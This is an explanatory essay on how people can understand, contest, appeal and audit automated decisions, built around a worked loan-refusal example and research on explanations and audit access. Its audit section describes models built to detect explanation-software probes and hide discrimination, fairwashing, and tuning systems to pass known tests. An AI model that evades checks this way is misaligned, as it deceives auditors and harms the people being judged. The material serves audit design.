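> Dear applicant, we have refused your loan application. A computer formula gave you 44 points, and you needed 50. A loan officer checked your file but did not have the power to approve the loan. The formula used three facts: your income of €32,000 a year, your debts of €7,000, and one late payment. On 3 March your bank told us that you had not paid the instalment due on 1 February within 30 days. If you did pay on time, you can send us a bank statement showing this. Without the late payment you would have 54 points, enough for approval. You can also tell us if your income or debts are wrong, or if there is something else we should know, such as a new job. Our credit manager, whose direct number is below, can change this decision and will answer you in writing within 14 days. If all three facts are right, you would qualify after repaying €3,000 of your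 debts, or with an income of €36,000, as long as nothing else changes. We will use the same formula until 31 December.

The second letter is more useful mainly because the applicant can check the late payment against a bank statement. It also separates contesting the decision from recourse, so someone with a false record doesn't start by repaying 3,000 euros. It identifies a person who can change the outcome, which a customer service number may not do. The date at the end matters because an applicant who spends six months repaying debt needs to know that the pass mark will still be 50.

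The letter doesn't rank the reasons, so its content is the same whether the developer compares the applicant with the average applicant or with someone who was barely approved. The lender could shorten the letter by leaving out the higher-income option, but it can't know whether this applicant is about to get a raise or has savings to pay off debt.

The letter's drawback for the lender is that it reveals the whole formula. The late payment lowers the score by ten points. Repaying 3,000 euros of debt raises it by six, or two per thousand, and an extra 4,000 euros of income also raises it by six, or 1.5 per thousand. If the lender wants to keep the formula secret, it could leave out the three scores. A reader could then still work out that 3,000 euros of debt counts as much as 4,000 euros of income, but not the exact penalty for a late payment. The applicant would still have almost everything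 they need to act, although some rules, including Colorado's draft for notices that federal law doesn't cover, would require the score.

### What lay people understand and want

Experiments with members of the public support parts of this design. In *"There Is Not Enough Information"*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) showed people different amounts of explanation for automated loan decisions and found that the amount affected how fairly informed they felt. In their comments, participants asked for explanations that were consistent with one another, showed whether a higher value for a factor helped or hurt, and suggested something a person could actually do. The second letter meets most of these requests, while "Income insufficient" leaves out how much income would be sufficient.

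People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of whether they understand it. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which described how different facts would have changed a decision, and others saw causal ones, which stated the reason for it. People who read counterfactuals predicted better than those who got no explanation, but no better than those who read causal explanations. They still trusted the counterfactuals more and found them more satisfying. The volunteers also understood categories more easily than continuous quantities. If this carries over to loans, applicants will understand an explanation about a late payment more easily than one about a trade-off between income and debt.

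Some complaints about algorithmic decisions have little to do with whether people understand them. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people decisions about things like loans and insurance, along with four styles of explanation, and found no style that was clearly best. Participants objected to being judged by what other people had done, and to the indignity of being turned into a number. Better wording won't remove these objections, but inviting people to add facts the formula ignores at least responds to them, provided somebody reads what they send.

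The participants in these experiments judged hypothetical cases and had less to lose than someone who needs a loan. The lender should therefore test its letter with people recently refused credit before sending it. It could ask them what they would do if the bank confirmed that the payment was on time. Someone who answers "repay some debt" has misunderstood the letter, even if they liked it.

### Whether the right changes much

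In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubt that rights to an explanation will help many people, because most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to use them. They argue that relying on these rights could create a "transparency fallacy", in which the right looks like a remedy but leaves the harm in place. They would put more weight on duties that don't depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments and certification. They also point out that explanations computed from complex models may not amount to the "meaningful information" the law requires.

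CK's experience supports them. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court's judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna. The dispute was over a contract worth 10 euros a month, and few people would persist for that long. An explanation of one refusal also can't show whether the lender treats women or immigrants worse than other applicants, since that requires comparing many cases.

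Suppose the lender refuses 200 of every 10,000 rejected applicants only because their records show a false late payment. If a tenth of those 200 check their records and complain, 20 get their loans. A better letter that doubled this rate would help 40 people and leave 160 wrongly refused. Correcting the banks' faulty reports would help all 200.

Part of the problem is that people have to ask for an explanation. American credit law requires lenders to tell applicants that they were refused and either why or how to find out, so applicants don't need to know beforehand that they have a right to the reasons. A duty to explain also affects decisions that nobody challenges, because it limits which systems an institution can use. An employer that drops a hiring tool because the vendor can't supply reasons protects every later applicant, including those who would never read an explanation.

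The objection about complex models is harder to answer because an applicant can't tell whether a readable letter is accurate. The obligation must therefore cover accuracy, as it does in both the Court's judgment and Colorado's draft.

Complaints, like officers' referrals, can also help people who don't complain. If 12 of the 20 people who complain name the same bank, the lender can check every late payment that bank has reported. This works only if the letters told people where the records came from and the staff who answer complaints write down which bank each person names.

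## Contesting a decision and having it reviewed

A refused applicant who repays 3,000 euros and applies again is using recourse. They accept the refusal as correct and change their own circumstances, which raises the score from 44 to 50. An applicant who shows that the bank recorded the late payment by mistake is contesting the decision. The score rises to 54 because the lender corrects its file, and the applicant's finances do not change.

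An applicant can easily choose the wrong one. If the record is false and the applicant repays 3,000 euros, they get the loan with a score of 50, although their score should now be 60. The lender never learns of the mistake, and the false record can lower the applicant's score by ten points again next time.

Researchers have worked out recourse in much more detail than contestation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, blame this mainly on a lack of clear definitions, but add that institutions have little incentive to give people evidence against their own decisions.

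### When a refusal is wrong

The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe in advance who will. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. "Normative" here refers only to the lender's own aim, which may or may not be a good one.

Since the lender has to predict, it must accept some risk of error. Suppose it wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%, given their income, debt and payment history. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows that rule using the true probability and the person's true data:

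approve if p(x) > t

Here x is the person's true data, p(x) is the share of people with such data who repay, and t is the lender's limit, 0.9. The lender doesn't know p or x for certain, so it uses a model's estimate of p and the data in its file. A refusal can be wrong because of an error in either one.

The two standards often give different results. If 93% of people with the applicant's true data repay, refusing the applicant is epistemically wrong, even if this applicant would have lost their job and defaulted. If 85% repay, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is normatively wrong for the 85 of every 100 such people who would have repaid.

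Freiesleben and colleagues hold institutions to their own principles because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. A lender that stands by its 90% limit has a reason to give way when someone shows that they meet it. The paper sorts what a person might show into four levels, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant shows |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid |
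| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true data meet its own limit |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about someone with similar data |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar data, perhaps without affecting any decision |

Only the top two concern the applicant's own refusal. Almost every model gets some people wrong, so an error in a similar case is a weak reason to reverse this refusal.

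### Why explanations of the model prove too little

Many researchers expected people to find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on three methods, assuming in each case that common sense is right.

A counterfactual explanation can reveal that a model treats very similar people differently. In the paper's example, which uses records of 1,000 German loan applicants, a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The model is probably wrong about one of the two requests, but the mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

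A slightly adapted version of one of their counterexamples shows how this can happen. Suppose one applicant has a 20% chance of repaying and another has 26%, the lender's minimum is 50%, and the model mistakenly doubles both chances. The first applicant is refused with an estimate of 40%, while the second gets a loan with an estimate of 52%. The first can rightly complain of inconsistency, but the lender should have refused both.

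LIME estimates whether each input helps or hurts people with data like the applicant's. For the German applicant, it estimated that asking for more money helped. If it shouldn't help, as common sense suggests, the model's estimates are wrong for at least some people with similar data, though they may still lead to the right decision. For example, a lender with a 90% minimum would refuse someone whose estimate is 70%, and would also refuse them at the true figure of 80%.

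Anchors, another method, searches for a few conditions that are enough to determine the decision for people like the applicant. The loan formula always refuses people with an income of at most 33,000 euros, a debt of at least 7,000 euros and at least one late payment, because their score can't exceed 45.5. Suppose an income above 32,500 euros were in fact enough for such a loan. The formula would then wrongly refuse some people who meet these conditions, but not necessarily this applicant, who earns 32,000 euros. Someone who earned more than 32,500 euros could object without using Anchors, since the refusal itself would break the rule.

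The German example probably exaggerates how often such oddities occur. The researchers let the model overfit its data, and it was right about only 68% of applicants. Since 70% were good risks, approving everyone would have been more accurate. But the researchers' argument doesn't depend on how common the oddities are. An error in a similar case can be a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that this refusal was wrong.

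### Evidence for reversing a refusal

The applicant can contest the refusal by showing that the lender's data are false and that the model would decide differently with the true data. The lender can hardly reply that its formula is unreliable, since it used the formula to refuse the loan. Not every error changes the decision. If the applicant's debt were really 6,000 euros instead of 7,000, the score would be 46 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their own data and try a limited number of other inputs.

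Refusing a loan can be right given the applicant's income, debt and late payments, but wrong once the lender knows that the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" and appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. They prove that giving an ideal predictor extra facts does not, on average, increase the number of wrong decisions it makes.

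Reviewers are imperfect predictors, and people who depart from a score often make the decision worse. The formula also has no weight for a job contract, so the applicant has to argue how much the contract should count. Some wrong refusals will remain impossible to challenge successfully. For example, someone who is going to win the lottery would repay the loan, but has no evidence of this when they apply.

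*Conflicting predictions from equally good models.* Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, including the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the developer could have used the same formula with a penalty of four points for each late payment, which would have given the applicant 50 points and the loan. Suppose also that both rules predict past repayments equally well, each being right about some people the other gets wrong. Then the lender can't defend this refusal by saying its rule is more accurate.

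Freiesleben and colleagues turn such disagreement into a number. Suppose the developer draws 20 models at random from those that are equally well justified, and six approve the applicant while 14 refuse. If approval is correct, 14 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, six are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. In general,

chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share approving and the share refusing

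The same calculation gives 50% for the two rules above, but two models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and nobody drew them at random. The developer also has to choose the models without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise an adviser could keep searching until some model approved the applicant, and the lender could search for models that refused.

Multiplicity seems a weaker ground for reversal than the other two that Freiesleben and colleagues list. A 30% minimum chance of error doesn't show which decision is right. A lender that approved everyone whom any good model approved would also accept more risk than it had chosen. It would be more reasonable to have a person examine cases where the models disagree. The models could also agree and still be wrong, because all 20 would use the same false late payment.

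Providing this evidence costs money, and letting people try other inputs may reveal how the model works. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that the right to contest a decision may be meaningless without such evidence, and that an institution unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### How much evidence should trigger a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask for less. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review or a rerun as a form of revocation. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. The German applicant's odd counterfactual could well meet that standard, so the two papers disagree less than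 they seem to.

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals work best for contesting discrimination. A rejected candidate may need only the statement "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview." *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes software that would produce such statements, telling candidates how many points they lost because of inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic, and that they would otherwise have advanced. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside ethical grounds such as discrimination, so their argument doesn't count against this use.

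The counterfactual a person receives may not be the one they need to contest a decision. A counterfactual for recourse must involve facts the person can change, such as their debt, while a discrimination claim usually concerns facts they can't, such as race or age. An institution that chooses which counterfactual to send can pick one that is harmless to itself. Checking for discrimination may also take many counterfactuals, because a model might reject someone who differed only in race and someone who differed only in sex, but accept someone who differed in both. Testing every combination takes seven counterfactuals for three such characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

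People may also need expert knowledge to use what they learn about a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used for low-skill service jobs. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would help him, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another candidate with the same result might not.

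Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find clerical errors, because the explanation an applicant receives may not mention the false record. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their data and asking whether it is correct.

For other cases, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the field. They compare the case worker to a doctor asking about a headache, since patients know their own habits but not which ones matter. An institution would have to limit the number of questions because a few test cases can reveal a simple formula, but one question is enough to test the effect of the late payment. The limit would fail if applicants shared their answers, and someone has to pay the case worker. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

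The papers also differ on whether the institution and the person contesting its decision want the same thing. In the setting Freiesleben and colleagues study, they do, because a bank loses business when it refuses someone who would repay. Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial, since an institution that admits a mistake may lose trust or face a lawsuit. Which view fits probably depends on the decision. An employer with 80 good candidates for one job loses little by rejecting the wrong one, so it has less reason than the bank to look for mistakes.

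### Challenging the rule itself

An applicant may accept that a payment was late but still object that a ten-point penalty is too harsh. Huang and Grote exclude such objections from their definition of contestability. They contrast it with a broader account by Alfrink and colleagues (2023), in which contestability protects people against "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust algorithmic decision-making" by keeping human intervention possible. On that account, people can challenge the policy as well as its result in their own case.

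Under the narrower definition, someone contesting a single decision has to find the error in it, but the institution has to justify using the formula at all. This is a clear advantage, because an applicant with one file shouldn't have to prove that a penalty is unfair to thousands of people. The drawback is that a reviewer may turn the applicant away because the formula worked as intended, without anyone answering the objection.

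People often challenge a decision and the system behind it at the same time. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records who contested a system, what they objected to and how the dispute ended. In Arkansas, people who received home care and public-interest groups challenged an algorithm's outputs, its design and the agency's practices, and the state abandoned the algorithm after seven years. In Houston, a challenge to the design and use of a system for rating teachers succeeded after three years. Protesters at Stanford got a vaccine distribution system withdrawn within a year. A similar dispute in Idaho is still unresolved after more than 14 years.

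The lender can answer one applicant before it settles its whole policy. But whoever reviews the case should be able to pass an objection to the people who set the penalty, and those people should have to reply.

### A review that can change the result

The draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law published in August 2026 describe the review of a contested decision in unusual detail. The reviewer must understand the subject, must not have made the original decision and, where feasible, must not work under the person who did. Senior managers may not steer the result or retaliate. No automated system covered by the rules may help with the review. A revised draft followed in October, so these details may change.

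At this lender, the credit manager could review a disputed late payment. If an officer had already referred the file and the manager had refused it, someone else would have to review the dispute. Someone else should also handle a complaint about the pass mark, because the manager set it.

The reviewer needs to see the original evidence. If they only ask the bank whether its records show a late payment, the bank will repeat the same false entry. They should ask for the date the money arrived and compare it with the applicant's bank statement. The August draft also has a rule for cases where neither side can prove its point. If the institution got the data from someone else and has no supporting document, the person's word is enough to establish that the data are wrong.

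What the reviewer should do next depends on the objection. In Contestability's comment on the rules, Thornhill gives the example of an employer that rejects an applicant for having four months of relevant experience when it wanted twelve. The applicant might dispute the figure, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the inference that someone with less experience would do the job badly. For the loan, the possibilities might look like this:

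| The applicant's objection | Evidence | What the reviewer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I paid on time" | Bank statement and the date the money arrived | Corrects the record and runs the formula again | 54 points and a loan |
| "You added it up wrong" | The recorded data and the formula | Redoes the sum | Still 44 if the formula worked |
| "You don't know about my new job" | Signed contract | Judges the case with the new fact | No score settles it, so the reviewer has to decide |
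| "Ten points is too harsh" | Repayment records of people who paid late | Passes the objection to the people who set the penalty | The refusal stands unless they change the rule |

A review is useless if it's the wrong kind. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's system counts rule violations against a tenant, but earlier investigations had cleared the tenant of some of them. Checking the software wouldn't help, so the reviewer has to read the evidence. In another, a shop refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer may stop after finding that the system worked and the customer's credit score was too low. That check would miss any evidence the customer had sent about something the system didn't consider.

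The reviewer must also be able to reverse the decision. Once the false late payment is corrected, the formula will approve the loan. In the job contract case, the score is still 44, so the reviewer needs the authority to approve the applicant anyway.

The August draft gives institutions ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to answer it. Where possible, they have to suspend the decision while they review it. Suspension matters most when someone would lose something they already have, such as a flat or a monthly benefit. A lender can't pay out a disputed loan, but it can keep the application open and hold the interest rate, although 45 days may be too long for someone buying a house.

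In its answer, the institution must tell the person what kind of review took place and give reasons specific to their evidence. "Our system considers payment history" would not be enough. The institution must also keep a record of what evidence the reviewer had and why they decided as they did. To refuse a review as commercially unreasonable, it must prove this with specific evidence. That would be difficult for the loan, because checking a date and redoing a sum takes only a few minutes.

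An institution can also send disputes to an outside body, which makes the review independent but makes it harder for the reviewer to get the disputed material. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, set up under the EU's Digital Services Act to hear disputes about decisions by Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms. According to a statement republished in Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, YouTube had not supplied any of the disputed content by the end of August 2025, so the centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes.

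After a successful challenge, the lender still has to get the bank to correct its record, or the next lender will receive the same false report. The lender should also correct the past data that the developer uses to set the weights. People wrongly recorded as paying late repay about as well as anyone else, so leaving these errors in the data makes late payments look less serious than they are. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, likewise discuss feedback loops as a way to make outside dispute bodies more effective.

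### What appeal figures show

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people who are mostly over 65, often require approval before a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by a health policy organisation, found that people appealed 11.5% of refusals that year, up from 7.5% in 2019, and that 80.7% of the 2024 appeals succeeded at least in part. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), a hospital association's summary, puts the number of full or partial refusals at 4.1 million. Together, these figures imply about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 were successful, and roughly 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. They don't show how many of the refusals involved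 an algorithm.

Appeals are more common on social media, where they take little effort. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, but warns that a few very large companies dominate the total.

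Far fewer people take a dispute to an outside body. Such bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. About a third of these were within its remit. The centre says most people don't know it exists.

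A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that an institution decides well. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms* cites an earlier KFF survey in which many people were confused about their insurance and did not know how to appeal. Appeal rates also vary so much between insurers that the quality of decisions alone probably does not explain the differences. In 2022, people appealed about 10% of refusals on average, but 50.4% of Cigna's, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations*.

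The share of all refusals that were wrong may also be lower than 80.7%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and a doctor may add documents that the insurer didn't have the first time. The share of reversible refusals would be about 9% if none of the unappealed ones would have been overturned on appeal, and about 81% if they were all as weak as the appealed ones. The appeal figures alone can't narrow this range much.

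Changes in the success rate are also hard to interpret. The rate may fall because the first decisions have improved or because reviewers have become stricter. An institution could also reduce reversals by appointing reviewers who rarely disagree with it.

A lender can learn more by reviewing refusals that nobody has challenged. Suppose again that false late payments caused 200 of 10,000 refusals and that only 20 of those people complained. The other 180 are among the 9,980 who didn't. If the lender picked 500 of these at random and checked each late payment with the bank that reported it, it would expect to find about nine false ones. If it found nine, it could estimate that about 95 to 340 of the people who never complained should have had a loan.

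## Auditors: examining systems from outside

An auditor examines a system against a standard but neither built the system nor uses it, which gives other people more reason to believe the findings. If a lender checks 500 loan refusals that nobody challenged and finds nine false records of late payments, the result is useful, but outsiders have to trust the lender, which drew the sample, questioned the banks and chose what to publish.

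### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

Internal auditors work for the lender, but not in the team that runs the formula. They can see almost everything, including complaints, old versions of the formula and tests that went badly, but they report to managers who may want to hide a bad result. In a commissioned audit, the lender hires an outside firm, which sees what the contract allows. Independent auditors, such as university researchers, journalists or a public audit office, are neither chosen nor paid by the lender. They can publish what they find, but unless a law gives them access, they see little more than an applicant does.

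The auditors who are freest to criticise a system therefore often have the least information about it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers mostly evaluated unreleased and proprietary AI systems themselves and disclosed the methods and results selectively.

An audit of the loan formula would go like this:

1. Fix the standard, such as a limit on how far approval rates may differ between groups.
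2. Obtain access to the formula, past decisions and documents.
3. Choose which cases to examine.
4. Test them, for example by checking late payments with the banks and recalculating each score with the version of the formula used on the day.
5. Report the results, and the access and methods behind them.
6. Return later to see whether the lender has fixed the faults.

The first step, choosing a standard, can decide the audit's outcome. Suppose a lender's formula uses only income, debt and payment record, and approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. The formula passes if the standard is that people with the same income, debt and payment record get the same result. American employment regulators have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that compares groups' success rates instead. The women's rate divided by the men's is 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75, which is below 0.8, so an auditor using this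 rule would look for discrimination. A lender that could choose the standard after seeing both results would choose the one it passed, so the auditor should publish the standard before testing.

Institutions can easily neglect the last step. City & State (2026) reported that New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, did return to a 2023 audit of how New York City's agencies use AI. The city had listed a record number of algorithmic tools that March, but it relied on agencies to report their own tools, and the list was still incomplete.

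### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues distinguish between black-box access to a system's outputs, white-box access to its internal workings, and outside-the-box access to information about how people built and used it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (black-box) | Submit test applicants and compare the results | Why the penalty is ten points, or what the system does with cases nobody tried |
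| Model internals (white-box) | Read the weights, trace a result through the model, search directly for inputs that make it fail | Which past loans the weights came from, and how officers use the score |
| Documents and data (outside-the-box) | Check the past loans, design choices and the lender's own test results | Whether the running system matches its description |

An auditor who can only send queries to a complex model can test just a tiny fraction of possible applicants. Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a result. If an online form turns people away before the formula scores them, an auditor who sees only "refused" can't tell whether the form or the formula was responsible. And a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

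Access to the internals helps most with complex models. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a neural network, and an auditor wanted to know whether it treats men and women differently. The auditor could submit pairs of files that differ only in gender, but matching results, however many, wouldn't prove that the network never treats them differently. An auditor with access to the internals could also train a small program to predict each applicant's gender from the quantities inside the network. If the program did no better than chance, that would be stronger evidence that the network doesn't distinguish between men and women. Casper and colleagues describe a similar test for political bias in chatbots, but warn that such methods are still imperfect.

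Auditors can use documents to decide where to look. If the documents show that the developer derived the weights from data on borrowers in one city, the auditor can concentrate on applicants from elsewhere. The auditor can also see from the lender's own test results what nobody has tested yet. But documents mostly describe what should happen. Chappidi and colleagues separate records about a system, such as its specification, from records it produces in use, such as logs. An auditor should compare the two, though both kinds can be incomplete. In the same researchers' survey, 16% of respondents said that their organisation had found problems in its records, including missing details.

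*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for queries, which show how the system really behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues wouldn't dispute that minimum. Queries plus documents are probably enough for the loan formula, because a few test applicants reveal all the weights, but probably not for a neural network that decides on thousands of loans.

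### The reply about secrecy and security

Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or let someone misuse a dangerous model. The objection has some force, since anyone who copies a model's weights then has their own copy of the model.

Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy of it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditors' analyses there. It can also give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. Or auditors can work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts can forbid disclosure, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors,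 because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

These safeguards are incomplete. An auditor might be able to reconstruct the model's weights from its answers to a series of requests, so somebody has to settle disputes over which requests are safe. Designing remote access that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit was still an open problem when they wrote. This difficulty justifies limiting how auditors get access, but it is a weak reason to refuse it.

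### Why the lender's own explanations are weak evidence

An auditor with little access may have to rely on the lender's own explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this fails when the two sides have conflicting interests. A developer looking for bugs wants the most revealing explanation, while a bank that expects an applicant to use the explanation against it wants one that nobody can contest.

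The bank can choose among explanations without lying, because complex models rarely have one true reason for a decision. According to Bordt and colleagues, whoever computes the explanation can choose the method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's boundary between approval and refusal and, for some methods, the people used for comparison. In one of their tests, four methods explained the same prediction by the same model from 12 inputs. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first input, while another method ranked the ninth as the most important. A bank could try all four and send the auditor the most convenient explanation.

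The choice of reference applicant can even hide an input completely. Suppose the lender's formula also deducted eight points from anyone living in a certain district. If the lender compared the applicant with someone from the same district, the district's share would be zero, and the auditor would not learn that the formula uses it.

Counterfactual explanations allow the same trick. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. The lender withholds the shorter, equally true explanation that it would have approved her if she were a man.

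Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a company can go further and build a model to deceive the explanation software. Many of the altered files that LIME and SHAP run through a model describe people who couldn't exist, and the researchers built models that recognise such files. These models discriminate when they decide about real people but use a harmless factor for the artificial files, so the software reports the harmless factor as the reason.

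Aïvodji and colleagues use the word "fairwashing" for a related method, in which a company presents a simple, fair-looking model as an explanation of an unfair one. For example, if the district rule changes the result for 20 of 1,000 applicants, a simple model without the rule could still match the real one for the other 980. It would then score 98% on overall fidelity, a measure developers use to check their explanations, but give the wrong result for exactly the applicants the auditor needs to find.

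Bordt and colleagues conclude that auditors should test decisions directly. An auditor who can query the model freely hardly needs the lender's explanation, and without any queries an auditor can do little more than check that the explanation is consistent with the decision. To find the district rule, the auditor would take realistic files, change only the address and compare the scores. Submitting the files through the ordinary application form would help, because the system couldn't distinguish them from real applications.

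Their argument applies less to clerical errors, such as a false late payment, because these lose the lender good customers. The lender has much less reason to reveal that it discriminates, but its explanation can still be useful because the auditor can check it. If the lender says the district doesn't matter, but two files that differ only in address get different scores, the auditor has found both that location affects the score and that the lender's explanation is false.

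### How many cases to examine

Suppose a fault affects 1% of the lender's decisions. A random case is free of it with probability 0.99, and 100 random cases are all free of it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The auditor therefore has a 63% chance of seeing the fault at least once. In general,

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of cases with the fault and n is the number of cases examined. With 300 cases, the chance rises to 95%. A useful shortcut is that an auditor needs about 3 ÷ p cases for a 95% chance, so a fault that affects one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

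The formula assumes that the auditor recognises the fault in every case that has it, but a false late payment looks just like a real one until someone asks the bank. If the auditor's checks reveal only half of the false ones, a fault in 1% of cases is as hard to find as one in 0.5%, and the chance of finding it in 300 cases drops from 95% to 78%. The formula also assumes that the cases are chosen at random, so it doesn't apply if the lender picks the 300 files.

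Random samples work badly when a fault is confined to a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants have recently moved from another country, and the system misreads the foreign payslips of one in ten of them. The fault then affects only 0.2% of all applicants.

| Sample | Applicants from the group | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random applicants | About 6 | 45% |
| 1,500 random applicants | About 30 | 95% |
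| 30 applicants chosen at random from the group | 30 | 96% |

An auditor can learn as much from 30 targeted files as from 1,500 random ones, provided the auditor knows which group to target and the lender knows who belongs to it. The auditor can get ideas for groups to try from complaints, officers' referrals and the developer's documents. The auditor should also draw a general sample, because a targeted one finds only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of.

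### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and race within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

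The audit reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that advances women at half the rate of men if the employer publishes the ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, because it applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use identical software but give it different weight, and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much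 weight an employer gives a score, and "null compliance" is the study's term for cases where they can't tell whether the employer has complied.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. This may help explain why nearly all impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Employers with worse results could have decided that the law did not cover their tools, or chosen not to publish the audit.

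For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit contains many ratios.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not have their sex recorded. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women whom it advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of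 the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

The law also lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors often omitted the ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants under this rule. The rule avoids publishing ratios based on a handful of people, but it excludes the groups for which a random sample is least informative. Requiring extra data on those groups would have been better.

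Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit containing none of its own decisions. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit didn't measure what the tool does and couldn't find bias in it.

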